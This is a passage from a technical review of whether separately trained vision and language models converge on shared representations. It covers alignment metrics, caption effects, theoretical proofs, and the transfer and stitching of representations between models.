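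The drop remained when the researchers removed near-duplicate images and repeated captions, searched for the best layers again at each size, or tried other models. They also had Google's Gemini write captions averaging 478 words for the million Wikipedia images. The longer captions raised the scores but did not prevent the drop. Galleries of 100,000 videos or sound clips showed the same pattern.

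### Coarse or local

Gröger and colleagues find that local structure converges and global structure mostly does not. Koepke and colleagues find that models share coarse structure but not fine structure. These findings are compatible because "local" in the first study and "coarse" in the second refer to the same measurement, ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Neither study found growing agreement on finer neighbours. In the million-item gallery, better language models no longer aligned more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = n/100.

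The two studies' CKA results are also compatible, because a score can be high without rising with capability. In one study, calibrated CKA no longer clearly rises with capability. In the other, it is high compared with CKA between two vision models.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports the view that the shared structure is coarse. Across several datasets and models, it reports much stronger alignment between the centres of clusters than between items within a cluster.

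The remaining dispute is partly over the word "convergence". For Koepke et al., two models have converged only if they agree at every scale, and by that definition the evidence so far is clearly against convergence. Much less agreement is enough for someone who wants to know whether a language model groups dogs with wolves and apart from trucks. You et al. disagree with the Aristotelian reading on substance, because they find growing agreement beyond immediate neighbourhoods. But their tests concern the links between items, so the results don't support the claim that distances converge.

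### One image with many captions

The standard test gives each image exactly one caption. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this by using a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption, or 11 generated captions per image. As they added images, mutual k-NN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. When they added captions instead, mutual k-NN fell from 0.110 to 0.008 and the other two measures stayed stable.

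This happens because an image's nearest neighbours are now mostly other images with the same caption, whereas a caption's nearest neighbours are captions of other images. So the neighbour lists stop matching, even though the overall arrangement has not changed.

So the tenfold drop in mutual k-NN in the 15-million result doesn't necessarily mean that the two models' representations are less alike than before. Real collections also contain many such cases. Before cleaning, about a quarter of the images in the Wikipedia data had more than one caption. The same-modality pairs still show that something differs between images and text at fine scales, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of that difference.

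### How well two models of one modality agree

The similarity between two models of the same modality is a more realistic maximum for a cross-modal score than 1. Koepke and colleagues measured this ceiling on ImageNet. Calibrated RSA was about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. As reported earlier, cross-modal pairs reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling in CKA and 51–58% in RSA.

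CKA gives heavy weight to strong directions. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the three strongest directions account for about 30% of the variance in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding all the other directions lowered RSA but changed CKA by only 0.01. Each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as the researchers added these weaker directions, so they are not noise. The researchers tested twelve language models on both single images and class averages, and RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of the 24 cases.

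Missing information in the captions explains only part of the shortfall. When Gemini wrote longer captions for the 1,024 Wikipedia images, cross-modal RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, but the gains levelled off at about 250 words. Two language models given the same long captions agreed at 0.92 to 0.99. With the original Wikipedia captions, which are terse, agreement between language models from different families fell to 0.75. The highest cross-modal score to expect is therefore lower in any study that uses those captions, including the one by Gröger and colleagues.

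Within a single ImageNet class, cross-modal RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for the whole ordering. This fits the coarse-and-fine account badly, because the share should be smaller within a class if fine structure were unshared. Two vision models can also differ in which of several similar dogs they rank as most alike, so the ceiling may be lower within a class, which would raise the percentage. Even so, it is too simple to say that models share categories but not details.

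Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, also use models trained on images and captions together as a comparison. They used galleries of 1,024 items and k = 10. On the Wikipedia data, the best layers of DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.143, while vision models reached 0.538 with each other. On MS-COCO and on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long human-written descriptions, the best separately trained pairs scored above 0.3, and same-modality pairs scored around 0.5.

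| Jointly trained model | Wikipedia | MS-COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

On MS-COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained pairs therefore scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are trained to match images to captions. The result reflects the measure as much as the models, because CLIP's training brings an image close to its own caption but doesn't directly require the two to have the same neighbours. A low score, such as 0.3, does not rule out very useful cross-modal matching.

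### Whether better language models still align better

Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 older language models in their set of 55 and used it to predict the alignment of the 36 newer ones. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if the line predicts worse than the newer models' average would. R² was 0.30 when performance was measured by HellaSwag and 0.49 when it was measured by prediction of Wikipedia text. It was −0.58 for ARC (school science questions), −0.66 for MMLU (general knowledge) and −1.75 for GSM8K. With CKA and RSA, R² was negative on all six benchmarks. Leaving out models with further training on instructions or reasoning did not restore the trend.

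A negative R² shows that the old line fails, which can happen even if better models still align somewhat better, for instance when the slope has become less steep. Herbst and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between MMLU scores and alignment with DINOv3 across 21 language models. They varied the captions:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (short, generated by a model) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
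| Wikipedia (short, noisy) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI (long, written by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Calibration left the DOCCI correlation at 0.66. Herbst and colleagues attribute the trend to clean, visually informative text rather than to length, because it also appears with shortened captions. This is plausible, but they tested only 21 models. The usual 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.32 to 0.85, and the one around 0.46 from 0.03 to 0.74. Several models also come from the same families, so they are not independent. There is fairly good evidence for a trend on DOCCI, but weaker evidence that it is stronger than on Wikipedia captions.

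The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Both find only a weak relationship on the Wikipedia captions, and neither finds a reliable one between alignment and school mathematics. They disagree about whether the cause is that alignment has levelled off in recent models or that poor captions hide its growth. Settling this would require fitting the line to older models on clean captions and then testing it on newer ones. The DOCCI result also comes from 1,024 items at a time, so it concerns coarse agreement and does not address the fall in larger galleries.

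Training method, as well as size, can raise the score. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations instead of the next token, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger. A trend across language models therefore depends on how developers train them as well as on how capable they are.

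### Which layers and directions carry the alignment

A single maximum over all layers doesn't show which layers agree. Herbst and colleagues compared every pair of layers and found cross-modal alignment mainly in later layers, but it never peaked in the final ones, so comparing only the final layers can miss much of the agreement. On the Wikipedia data, the peak of 0.143 was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B.

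They also compressed each model's vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. On the Wikipedia data, alignment stayed the same or improved slightly for most models when they kept 40% of the variance. About 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the alignment. Much stronger compression made the score collapse.

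Other studies report fewer dimensions. RSA peaked at three directions, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* finds most of the alignment in the first ten. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Three directions can be enough to rank all pairs roughly by similarity, but picking out an item's ten nearest neighbours takes finer distinctions. Keeping most of the alignment is also a looser threshold than losing none of it. But the ten-dimension result holds for several measures, so the studies may still disagree. All of them find the shared part in a small fraction of the available dimensions.

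### A checklist for reading an alignment score

1. Look for a shuffled baseline that repeats the whole search over layers. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
2. Ask what untrained networks of the same design score on the same inputs, especially if both models process text.
3. Read k and the gallery size together. Ten neighbours out of 1,000 and ten out of a million test different things.
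4. Compare the score with that of two good models of one modality on the same items, preferably from different families.
5. Want at least one measure based on neighbours and one that ranks all pairs. A high CKA can rest on three directions.
6. Check the captions for noise, duplicates and several descriptions of one image.
7. For a trend across models, check how many there are, which benchmark ranks them, and whether the claim concerns a correlation or a prediction for newer models.

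## When separately trained models should agree

Image and text models share some structure, most of it coarse. Researchers have offered several explanations for why a network trained only on text would share anything with one trained only on images, and a few of these explanations come with proofs. The proofs are useful mostly because they make explicit what the explanations assume about the data and the training.

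### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why models should converge on similar representations. First, a representation that works for many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations qualify. They regard next-token prediction as a diverse set of tasks. Second, if a single best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be capable of expressing it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. Third, training tends to find simple ways to fit the data, even when a large network could fit it in needlessly complicated ways, and they suppose that this tendency grows with network size.

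These pressures could explain why two image classifiers converge, but not why the best representation for images should also be the best one for text. This explanation also assumes a single best representation, but networks A and B in the opening example compute the same outputs from different hidden vectors, so the loss alone can't determine which one training produces.

Separately trained models might instead agree because of how they are trained. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It shows that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, brings two such networks to the same representation up to a rotation, even if their widths, depths and training data differ. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property. *Representation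 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) objects that this setting is too simple, because a network whose layers all hold the same representation up to rotation and scale amounts to a single layer, while real networks gain a great deal from depth.

### Learning which events occur together

Huh and colleagues use an idealised world to connect the modalities. Suppose a camera and a narrator follow the same sequence of events. Each event is a dog, a wolf, a car or a fire engine, all equally common. The table gives invented probabilities for what a second event will be if it is drawn from close in time to the first.

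| Event | Dog nearby | Wolf nearby | Car nearby | Fire engine nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Wolf | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Car | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Fire engine | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments (a positive pair) or from two random moments (a negative pair). If a share q of the training pairs is positive, the odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are

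q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b)),

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring close together. The learner has to express the logarithm of these odds as the inner product of two vectors, so its best solution is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. For the dog and the wolf it is ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.18, and for the dog and the car it is ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.92.

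Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same image or the same sentence. The camera's data and the narrator's data then contain the same co-occurrences, so both models learn the same PMI table. The constant cancels in distances computed from inner products. The two models therefore arrange the events identically, up to a rotation and a shift, although neither was trained on the other's data.

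Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed the PMI, and used it to place the colours in three dimensions. They did the same with the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. The layouts from pixels and from words both roughly resembled the one that describes human colour perception. The comparison was made by eye and covers few words, but here co-occurrence in pixels and in text does lead to a similar arrangement.

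### Where images and captions depart from the ideal

The assumption of a one-to-one match between events and observations fails most plainly. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and many photographs fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. In a small test, they had a language model shorten long image descriptions to various lengths, and alignment was higher for the longer versions. But Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions alone don't close the gap in alignment. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) also supports the idea of a limit, reporting weaker alignment in datasets where each modality carries more information that the others lack.

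Bangachev and colleagues raise four further problems with the PMI account:

- Text and images may have different co-occurrence statistics. People write about fire engines for different reasons than they photograph them.
- A model's vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the PMI table covers billions of items. The vectors can reproduce it only if the table is much simpler than its size suggests. The table must also be one that inner products can express at all. Huh and colleagues prove this for worlds where events are sufficiently likely to recur close to themselves and the other entries vary little.
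- Some contrastive models, CLIP among them, also learn how strongly to scale the inner products, which changes the best solution.
- Language models and many vision models aren't contrastive learners in the first place.

### A theorem about training pairs

In the PMI argument, events determine which observations belong together, whereas in Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, the developer chooses. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to two inputs that the developer has marked as a positive pair. Another term in the loss stops it from giving every input the same vector.

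Their world has finitely many states z, with probabilities p(z). Each modality m observes the world through a rendering gₘ, which turns every state into a different input, such as a photograph or a sentence. The developer draws pairs of states (z, z′) from a symmetric distribution π, in which each state appears with its usual frequency. In the simplest version, the encoder f minimises

E‖f(gₘ(z)) − f(gₘ(z′))‖²

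under the condition that its k output dimensions have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. This condition is called whitening.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that if all modalities share the same π, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then every optimal encoder satisfies

fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z),

with a single embedding h of the world and one rotation Qₘ for each modality. The proof is short. Because a rendering never maps two states to the same input, an encoder of inputs is just a function of states written in other coordinates. All modalities therefore solve the same problem, and their solutions can differ only as much as solutions to that problem can.

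The hard part is showing that the solution is unique. Under whitening, the loss equals 2k − 2(μ₁ + … + μₖ), where each μ is the correlation between one dimension's values at the two ends of a positive pair. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the k uncorrelated features that positive pairs preserve best. After the table of pairs is rescaled by the states' frequencies, these features are its eigenvectors and the correlations are their eigenvalues. The solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th correlation is strictly larger than the next.

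The four-event table can serve as π. Positive pairs best preserve the feature that separates animals from vehicles. Both members of a pair fall on the same side 80% of the time, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The next feature separates the car from the fire engine (correlation 0.4), and the third separates the dog from the wolf (0.2). With k = 2, the encoder keeps only the first two features, so it gives the dog and the wolf the same vector. A vision model and a text model trained on these pairs would both do this.

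If cars and fire engines were linked just as dogs and wolves are, the last two correlations would tie at 0.2. One model could use its second dimension to separate cars from fire engines and the other could use it to separate dogs from wolves, with equal loss. With k = 3, the models would agree perfectly without having learned which states are similar, because whitening alone would put all four states at equal distances from each other.

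### When the pairs differ

Now suppose the text model's pairs come from a slightly different world, in which the two blocks of the table trade places. A dog's partner is a wolf 20% of the time instead of 30%, and a car's partner is a fire engine 30% of the time instead of 20%. The remaining probability still goes to pairs of the same kind.

| State | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, 1.41) |
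| Wolf | (1, 0) | (1, −1.41) |
| Car | (−1, 1.41) | (−1, 0) |
| Fire engine | (−1, −1.41) | (−1, 0) |

Both models still separate animals from vehicles, but their second dimensions now encode different things. After the rotation that best aligns them, the root-mean-square distance between their vectors is 1.41, compared with 2 for two unrelated whitened embeddings.

Balestriero and LeCun bound this distance. With K₁ and K₂ for the two rescaled tables of pairs, it is at most

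(2√2 / δ) · min(√k ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂, ‖K₁ − K₂‖F),

where δ is the gap between the k-th correlation and the next in the second table, and the two norms measure the size of the difference between the tables. Here δ is 0.2 and the bound is 4, which is no help, since it exceeds the distance between unrelated embeddings. But the formula does identify what matters: small differences between the pairs do little harm if the gap is large. A similar argument applies to blocks of features, so models should agree best on the few features that stand out most clearly. This fits the earlier finding that most of the alignment lies in a small number of dimensions.

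*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) points out that if both halves of every positive pair show the same state, such as two captions of one photograph, every feature of the states has a correlation of exactly 1. There is then no gap, and the theorem no longer selects a solution. An encoder can still learn from such pairs to ignore a caption's wording, but the pairs don't determine which differences between scenes it should keep. Most of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments use pairs of this kind, and they acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. If separately trained encoders nevertheless agree, something else must be helping, such as words shared by captions of different scenes, or networks' tendency to give similar inputs similar vectors.

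### Detail that belongs to one modality

Balestriero and LeCun use "nuisance" to mean information that the state of the world doesn't determine and that the other modality can't match, such as a photograph's viewpoint or a caption's choice of words. An encoder that uses dimensions to represent nuisance has fewer left for alignment.

To measure this, average an encoder's vectors over all observations of each state, and let C be the covariance matrix of these averages. The share of the embedding that the state explains is ρ = tr(√C)/k, which is 1 if the encoder ignores nuisance completely. For two whitened encoders, the mean squared distance after the best rotation is at least

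2k(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the smaller of their two shares. Unrelated embeddings have a distance of 2k.

Whether an encoder learns nuisance features depends on its training pairs. Balestriero and LeCun call a pair good views if it consists of two separate observations, such as two people's descriptions of a scene, and bad views if it consists of two altered copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two fragments of a caption. Fragments of one caption share its style. Suppose they preserve the two best features of the world, the animal–vehicle distinction and one other, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, and the style with 0.5. A two-dimensional encoder will keep the animal–vehicle distinction and the style, and its squared distance to any image encoder will be at least 2 out of a maximum of 4. Two people's captions don't share a style, so good views avoid this problem.

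Data can partly make up for bad views. When masking removes enough words from the captions of two different scenes, the same words may remain, which links the scenes. These links depend on what the collection contains, so they may not match those in another modality.

### Why next-token prediction fixes less

Language models don't whiten their vectors, and this leaves them more freedom. A language model computes the probability of the next token y in context x as

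p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is its final vector for the context and g(y) is the output vector of the token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two models that predict exactly the same probabilities. For any two tokens a and b, the sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

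log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Both models must agree on this number in every context. If the vectors have M dimensions, we can write the differences g(a) − g(b) for M pairs of tokens as the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = A f′(x) with one fixed matrix A. Invertibility requires at least M + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied output vectors. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so this requirement is easy to satisfy. *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models that lack this variety or have different numbers of dimensions.

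The result can't be strengthened to say that the representations differ only by a rotation. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix G, and every g(y) by the transposed inverse of G, leaves every score unchanged. G could stretch one direction tenfold, as in network D of the opening example, and give many items different nearest neighbours. Two language models with identical predictions can therefore have low similarity as measured by mutual k-NN or CKA.

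The theorem also does not carry over directly to a language model and a vision model, which predict different things. It covers only the final vector before the output, whereas Herbst and colleagues found that cross-modal alignment peaks in earlier layers.

The predictions also have to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct two models whose predictions become almost identical while no linear map relates their representations. They arrange the clusters of inputs for different answers in a different order in each model, then lengthen the output vectors. Both models come to assign nearly all the probability to the same answers, so the differences between their predictions vanish, but the order of the clusters stays different. The researchers also found that some ordinary classifiers trained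 on small photographs performed equally well with quite different representations. In their synthetic experiments, however, wider networks had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that representations come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. The pressures named by Huh and colleagues may matter here, since the loss alone allows the representations to differ.

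Balestriero and LeCun add that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA with bad views. Its loss rewards a match between a context and the next token, and the softmax denominator keeps the representations from collapsing. A text and its continuation share nuisance features such as author and style, so the model should use some of its dimensions to represent them. Balestriero and LeCun present this as a prediction to test, because their result about nuisance features assumes a single encoder for both halves of a pair.

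### Tests with captions and video

The test used Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five human captions each. An image encoder was trained on 29,000 of the photographs, and text encoders with 33 million parameters were trained separately on the captions. The text encoders differed only in their training method. Good views were pieces of text from different captions of the same photograph, and bad views were pieces of a single caption. A control model predicted the next token in two captions of the same photograph, one after the other, so its training data also showed which captions belong together.

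| Training of the text encoder | Mutual k-NN with the new image encoder | Mutual k-NN with DINOv2 | Correct caption ranked first, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.062 | 0.232 | 24.6% |
| Bad views | 0.047 | 0.132 | 13.3% |
| Next token | 0.042 | 0.122 | 11.8% |
| Next token, two captions in a row | 0.043 | 0.132 | 13.7% |

Good views roughly double the agreement with DINOv2. Chance is 0.01 for mutual k-NN and 0.1% for the last column, which required fitting one rotation on about 1,000 separate pairs. The researchers tuned the settings only for good views, but stopping the next-token model at its best point raised its score only from 11.8% to 13.4%.

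They also measured how much of each text encoder's embedding the photograph explains, rather than the wording. In the 32 strongest dimensions, ρ was 0.80 with good views, 0.66 with bad views and 0.61 with next-token prediction. The corresponding lower bounds on the squared distance to DINOv2 are 12.6, 22.1 and 25.1. The measured distances were 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3, compared with 64 for unrelated embeddings. They follow the predicted order, but even the good-view encoder's distance is more than twice its lower bound, so most of its misalignment has causes other than wording. One may be that DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs.

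Video clips made it possible to vary the training pairs for both encoders. The image encoder learned either from different frames of a clip (good views) or from crops of one frame (bad views), and the text encoder learned either from different captions (good views) or from parts of one caption (bad views). Mutual k-NN between the two encoders was 0.067 with good views of both images and text, 0.059 with good views of text only, 0.043 with good views of images only, and 0.039 with good views of neither. But DINOv2, which is itself trained on crops, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). This is good support for the idea that models agree when their training pairs do, even when the pairs are bad views.

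### Tests with web text

The larger experiments used Recap-DataComp, a collection of 940 million web images. Each image comes with its alt-text (the description in the web page's code) and two machine-written captions. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on these texts and measured its alignment with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. With good views, the encoder reached an alignment of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. The same encoder trained with next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, 42 times as many.

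That ratio probably overstates the advantage. The researchers didn't score any earlier checkpoints of the next-token run, so it may have reached 0.11 sooner. Each good-view sample also contains three texts, so the ratio falls to 14 when measured in tokens. In a fairer comparison, with 21.6 million samples for each method, a smaller encoder scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction.

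After 900 million samples, the good-view encoder averaged 0.184 on the Wikipedia pairs over three training runs. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest language model tested, scored 0.154. On 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO, the encoder scored 0.161, and no language model exceeded 0.113. A fourth run, which doubled the weight of the term against collapse, reached only 0.121 on the Wikipedia pairs. The researchers chose the lower weight for their other runs after seeing this result, so they partly tuned the encoder on the benchmark. All four runs average 0.168, still above the 72B model's score.

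Balestriero and LeCun also tested whether a rotation is the right map. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from the text encoder's vectors, then gave it rotated vectors from a vision model so that it described images. They fitted the map on 30,000 Flickr pairs and scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation on Flickr (0.531 against 0.504) but worse on MS-COCO (0.635 against 0.802). A small neural network did worse on both. The rotation transferred best to MS-COCO, as expected if the spaces differ mainly by a rotation, but a map with less freedom also overfits less, which would help it in any case. The match is also loose, with an average cosine of about 0.3 between a rotated image vector and its caption's vector in the basic version of the system.

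### How images enter the text

The good-view encoder processes only text, but its training depends on images. The training requires knowing which texts describe the same scene, and in these datasets the images supply that grouping. In the web collection, a vision-language model also generated two of the three texts from the images. That model processes images through CLIP, so what CLIP learned from image–caption pairs can reach the text encoder.

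Balestriero and LeCun examined this by changing the texts. The scores below are for the smaller text encoder on the Wikipedia pairs.

| Texts for each image | Number of images | Good views | Bad views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two machine captions | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two machine captions | 50 million | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Alt-text and a paraphrase of it | 2.24 million | 0.060 | – |
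| Alt-text | 2.24 million | – | 0.055 |

A language model without access to the images wrote the paraphrases. With these paraphrases, good views reached only 0.060, compared with 0.107 for the alt-text and machine captions of the same images. The good views still scored higher than bad views of the alt-text in every run, so the method has a small effect without a captioning model.

With the two machine captions alone, the scores for good and bad views differ by only 0.004, although good views are still clearly better at finding the right Flickr caption (38.6% against 32.5%). Replacing alt-text with machine captions raises the bad-view score from about 0.056 to 0.092. Much of the encoder's lead over the 72B language model may therefore come from the literal image descriptions it was given, which were written by a system that had learned to connect images with words.

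The comparisons between training methods on identical texts don't have this problem, and they are good evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment. They are weaker evidence for the original Platonic hypothesis, which is about models that converge without training data that marks which texts describe the same thing.

### Shared attributes, bias and noise

Bangachev and colleagues start from the items rather than the training pairs. They assume that each item has a small number of attributes out of a long list, and that a model represents the item as a sum of directions, one for each attribute:

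f(X) = A(Z ∘ M) + η.

Z lists which attributes item X has and is the same for every model. M lists the strength a model gives each attribute, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the model's directions for the attributes. Both A and M reflect the biases of architecture and training, and η is noise from limited training data.

If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity of two items depends mainly on the attributes they share. A dog and a wolf share "animal" and "furry", while a dog and a fire engine may share no attributes. Two models that give "furry" different strengths will place the dog and the wolf at different distances from each other, but both will place the dog closer to the wolf than to the fire engine. This would explain why models agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart items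 are.

The researchers looked for the shared signal using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They trained one autoencoder, with 16,384 features, for each of 30 representations from language models, text encoders, vision models and models such as CLIP. On samples of 1,000 items from MS-COCO, mutual k-NN was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original vectors, especially across modalities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models within one modality, which may have similar biases that the sparse features remove.

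This fits the account, but the processing may contribute to the gain. The researchers dropped every feature that was active on more than 10% of the items, which removes what most items have in common. A much simpler correction, subtracting the average vector and rescaling, also raised alignment for every pair of models. Part of the sparse features' advantage may come from a similar effect rather than from having found the true attributes.

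The evidence on noise comes from single English words. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text encoders on groups of 500 words, from common to rare, and found higher alignment for common words. Alignment fell roughly in proportion to 1/√frequency, the rate at which the error of an average grows as the sample shrinks. The trend persisted when they used only single-token words or only one part of speech. If noise works the same way across modalities, models trained on more data should align better simply because their estimates are more precise. The experiment can't confirm this for images because it compares only text models. The largest model in the study also has only 4 billion parameters.

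## Carrying a direction from one model into another

A similarity score describes items a researcher has already paired. In a harder test, the researcher fits a map between two models using some concepts, then checks whether it also works on concepts left out of the fit. If it does, the models share structure regular enough to support predictions about new concepts.

### Predicting where an unseen concept lands

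Suppose one model places "cat" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 1), while another places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), maps both words from the first model to the second. The first model has "wolf" at (0.8, 0.6), so the second should have it at (−0.6, 0.8). If the second model has "wolf" at (−0.5, 0.9), the prediction is good, with a cosine of 0.99 between the predicted and actual positions. If it is at (0.9, −0.3), the map fits the first two words but does not generalize.

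If any linear map is allowed, only wolf tests the map. In two dimensions, a linear map can send any two independent vectors to any two targets, so a perfect fit on cat and car is guaranteed. If the map must be a rotation or reflection, fixing where cat goes leaves only the quarter turn and one reflection. The reflection would put car at (1, 0), so the position of car is also a partial test.

The two maps can also make different predictions. If the second model had car at (−2, 0), the linear map would stretch that direction and predict (−1.2, 0.8) for wolf. The best rotation would still be the quarter turn, which predicts (−0.6, 0.8). The linear map is right if the second model stretches the whole direction, and the rotation is right if only car is out of place. In real models, which have thousands of dimensions, researchers usually regularize the linear map with ridge regression.

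The best rotation has a direct formula, known as orthogonal Procrustes. Put the paired vectors in the rows of X and Y, decompose YᵀX into UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and take

R = UVᵀ.

If the models have different widths, R rotates a subspace that the two have in common and drops the rest.

A linear map has more freedom than a rotation, but this seems to matter little for matching images with captions. *SOTAlign* (2026) reports that a rotation ranked the right item first in 21.1% of MS-COCO searches, and a linear map trained to separate right from wrong pairs did so in 24.2%. After further training with unpaired images and texts, the rotation reached 30.0% and the linear map 28.5%. The method failed when it started with only 100 known pairs.

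The right map also depends on whether the direction is used for steering or probing. Steering adds a displacement to a model's state, while probing takes the dot product of the state and a direction to get a score, such as how furry an animal is. If the second model's states are M times the first model's, a displacement δ becomes Mδ, but a probe w has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same score. For example, if M stretches only the first axis, by a factor of ten, the direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) as a displacement and (0.1, 1) as a probe. If M is a rotation, the two results are the same. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) works out these rules for language models. A map between models of different widths has no inverse, so the paper fits a separate map from the second model to the first and uses its transpose for probes.

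A map can carry directions for concepts quite unlike those it was fitted on. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fitted maps between vision-language models on photographs of neutral faces, then used them to carry directions for emotions. For pairs that included Ministral-3, the raw directions were almost perpendicular. After mapping, the cosine between the carried direction and the target model's own was 0.64–0.72, and the carried direction steered the target towards and away from the emotion. Maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs gave cosines of 0.39–0.49 and also worked. Emotion directions derived from text still steered selectively at cosines of 0.18–0.29. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a map has found the target's own direction.

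### Stitching one model to another

Stitching tests a map by running the second model on its output. With A for the first model and B for the second, the stitched model computes

output(x) = B_late(S · A_early(x)),

where S is the map and usually the only part that the researcher trains. There are several ways to train it. One rewards correct answers from the whole stitched model, another rewards the same outputs as B gives by itself, and a third only asks that S reproduce B's vectors at the point where the models join.

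*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) criticises all three. Training on outputs can be too lenient, because S may rely on quirks in how B's later layers reach a decision. Matching the vectors directly can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that don't affect B's later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitched model to reproduce B's internal states from the join up to the second-to-last layer. S may also solve part of the task by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights, so that any success comes from S and B.

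The captioning experiment that Huh and colleagues cite included this control. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues used image captions to train a single linear layer between an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, without changing either model. On pictures of 50 kinds of animal, GPT-J named the right animal in 59% of captions with CLIP as the encoder, 43% with a network trained on ImageNet labels, and 13% with BEIT, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images without labels or text. With a random encoder, it named the right animal in 0.4% of captions.

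When the language model got the animal wrong with BEIT, it usually named a similar one, so BEIT's vectors conveyed coarse visual properties but not exact categories. The language model answered fewer questions about pictures correctly with BEIT's input (31.7%) than with no picture (37.0%). Training BEIT further to classify labelled images raised its caption score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9, so labels without sentences were enough to make an image encoder much easier to connect to a language model.

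### Matching without any pairs

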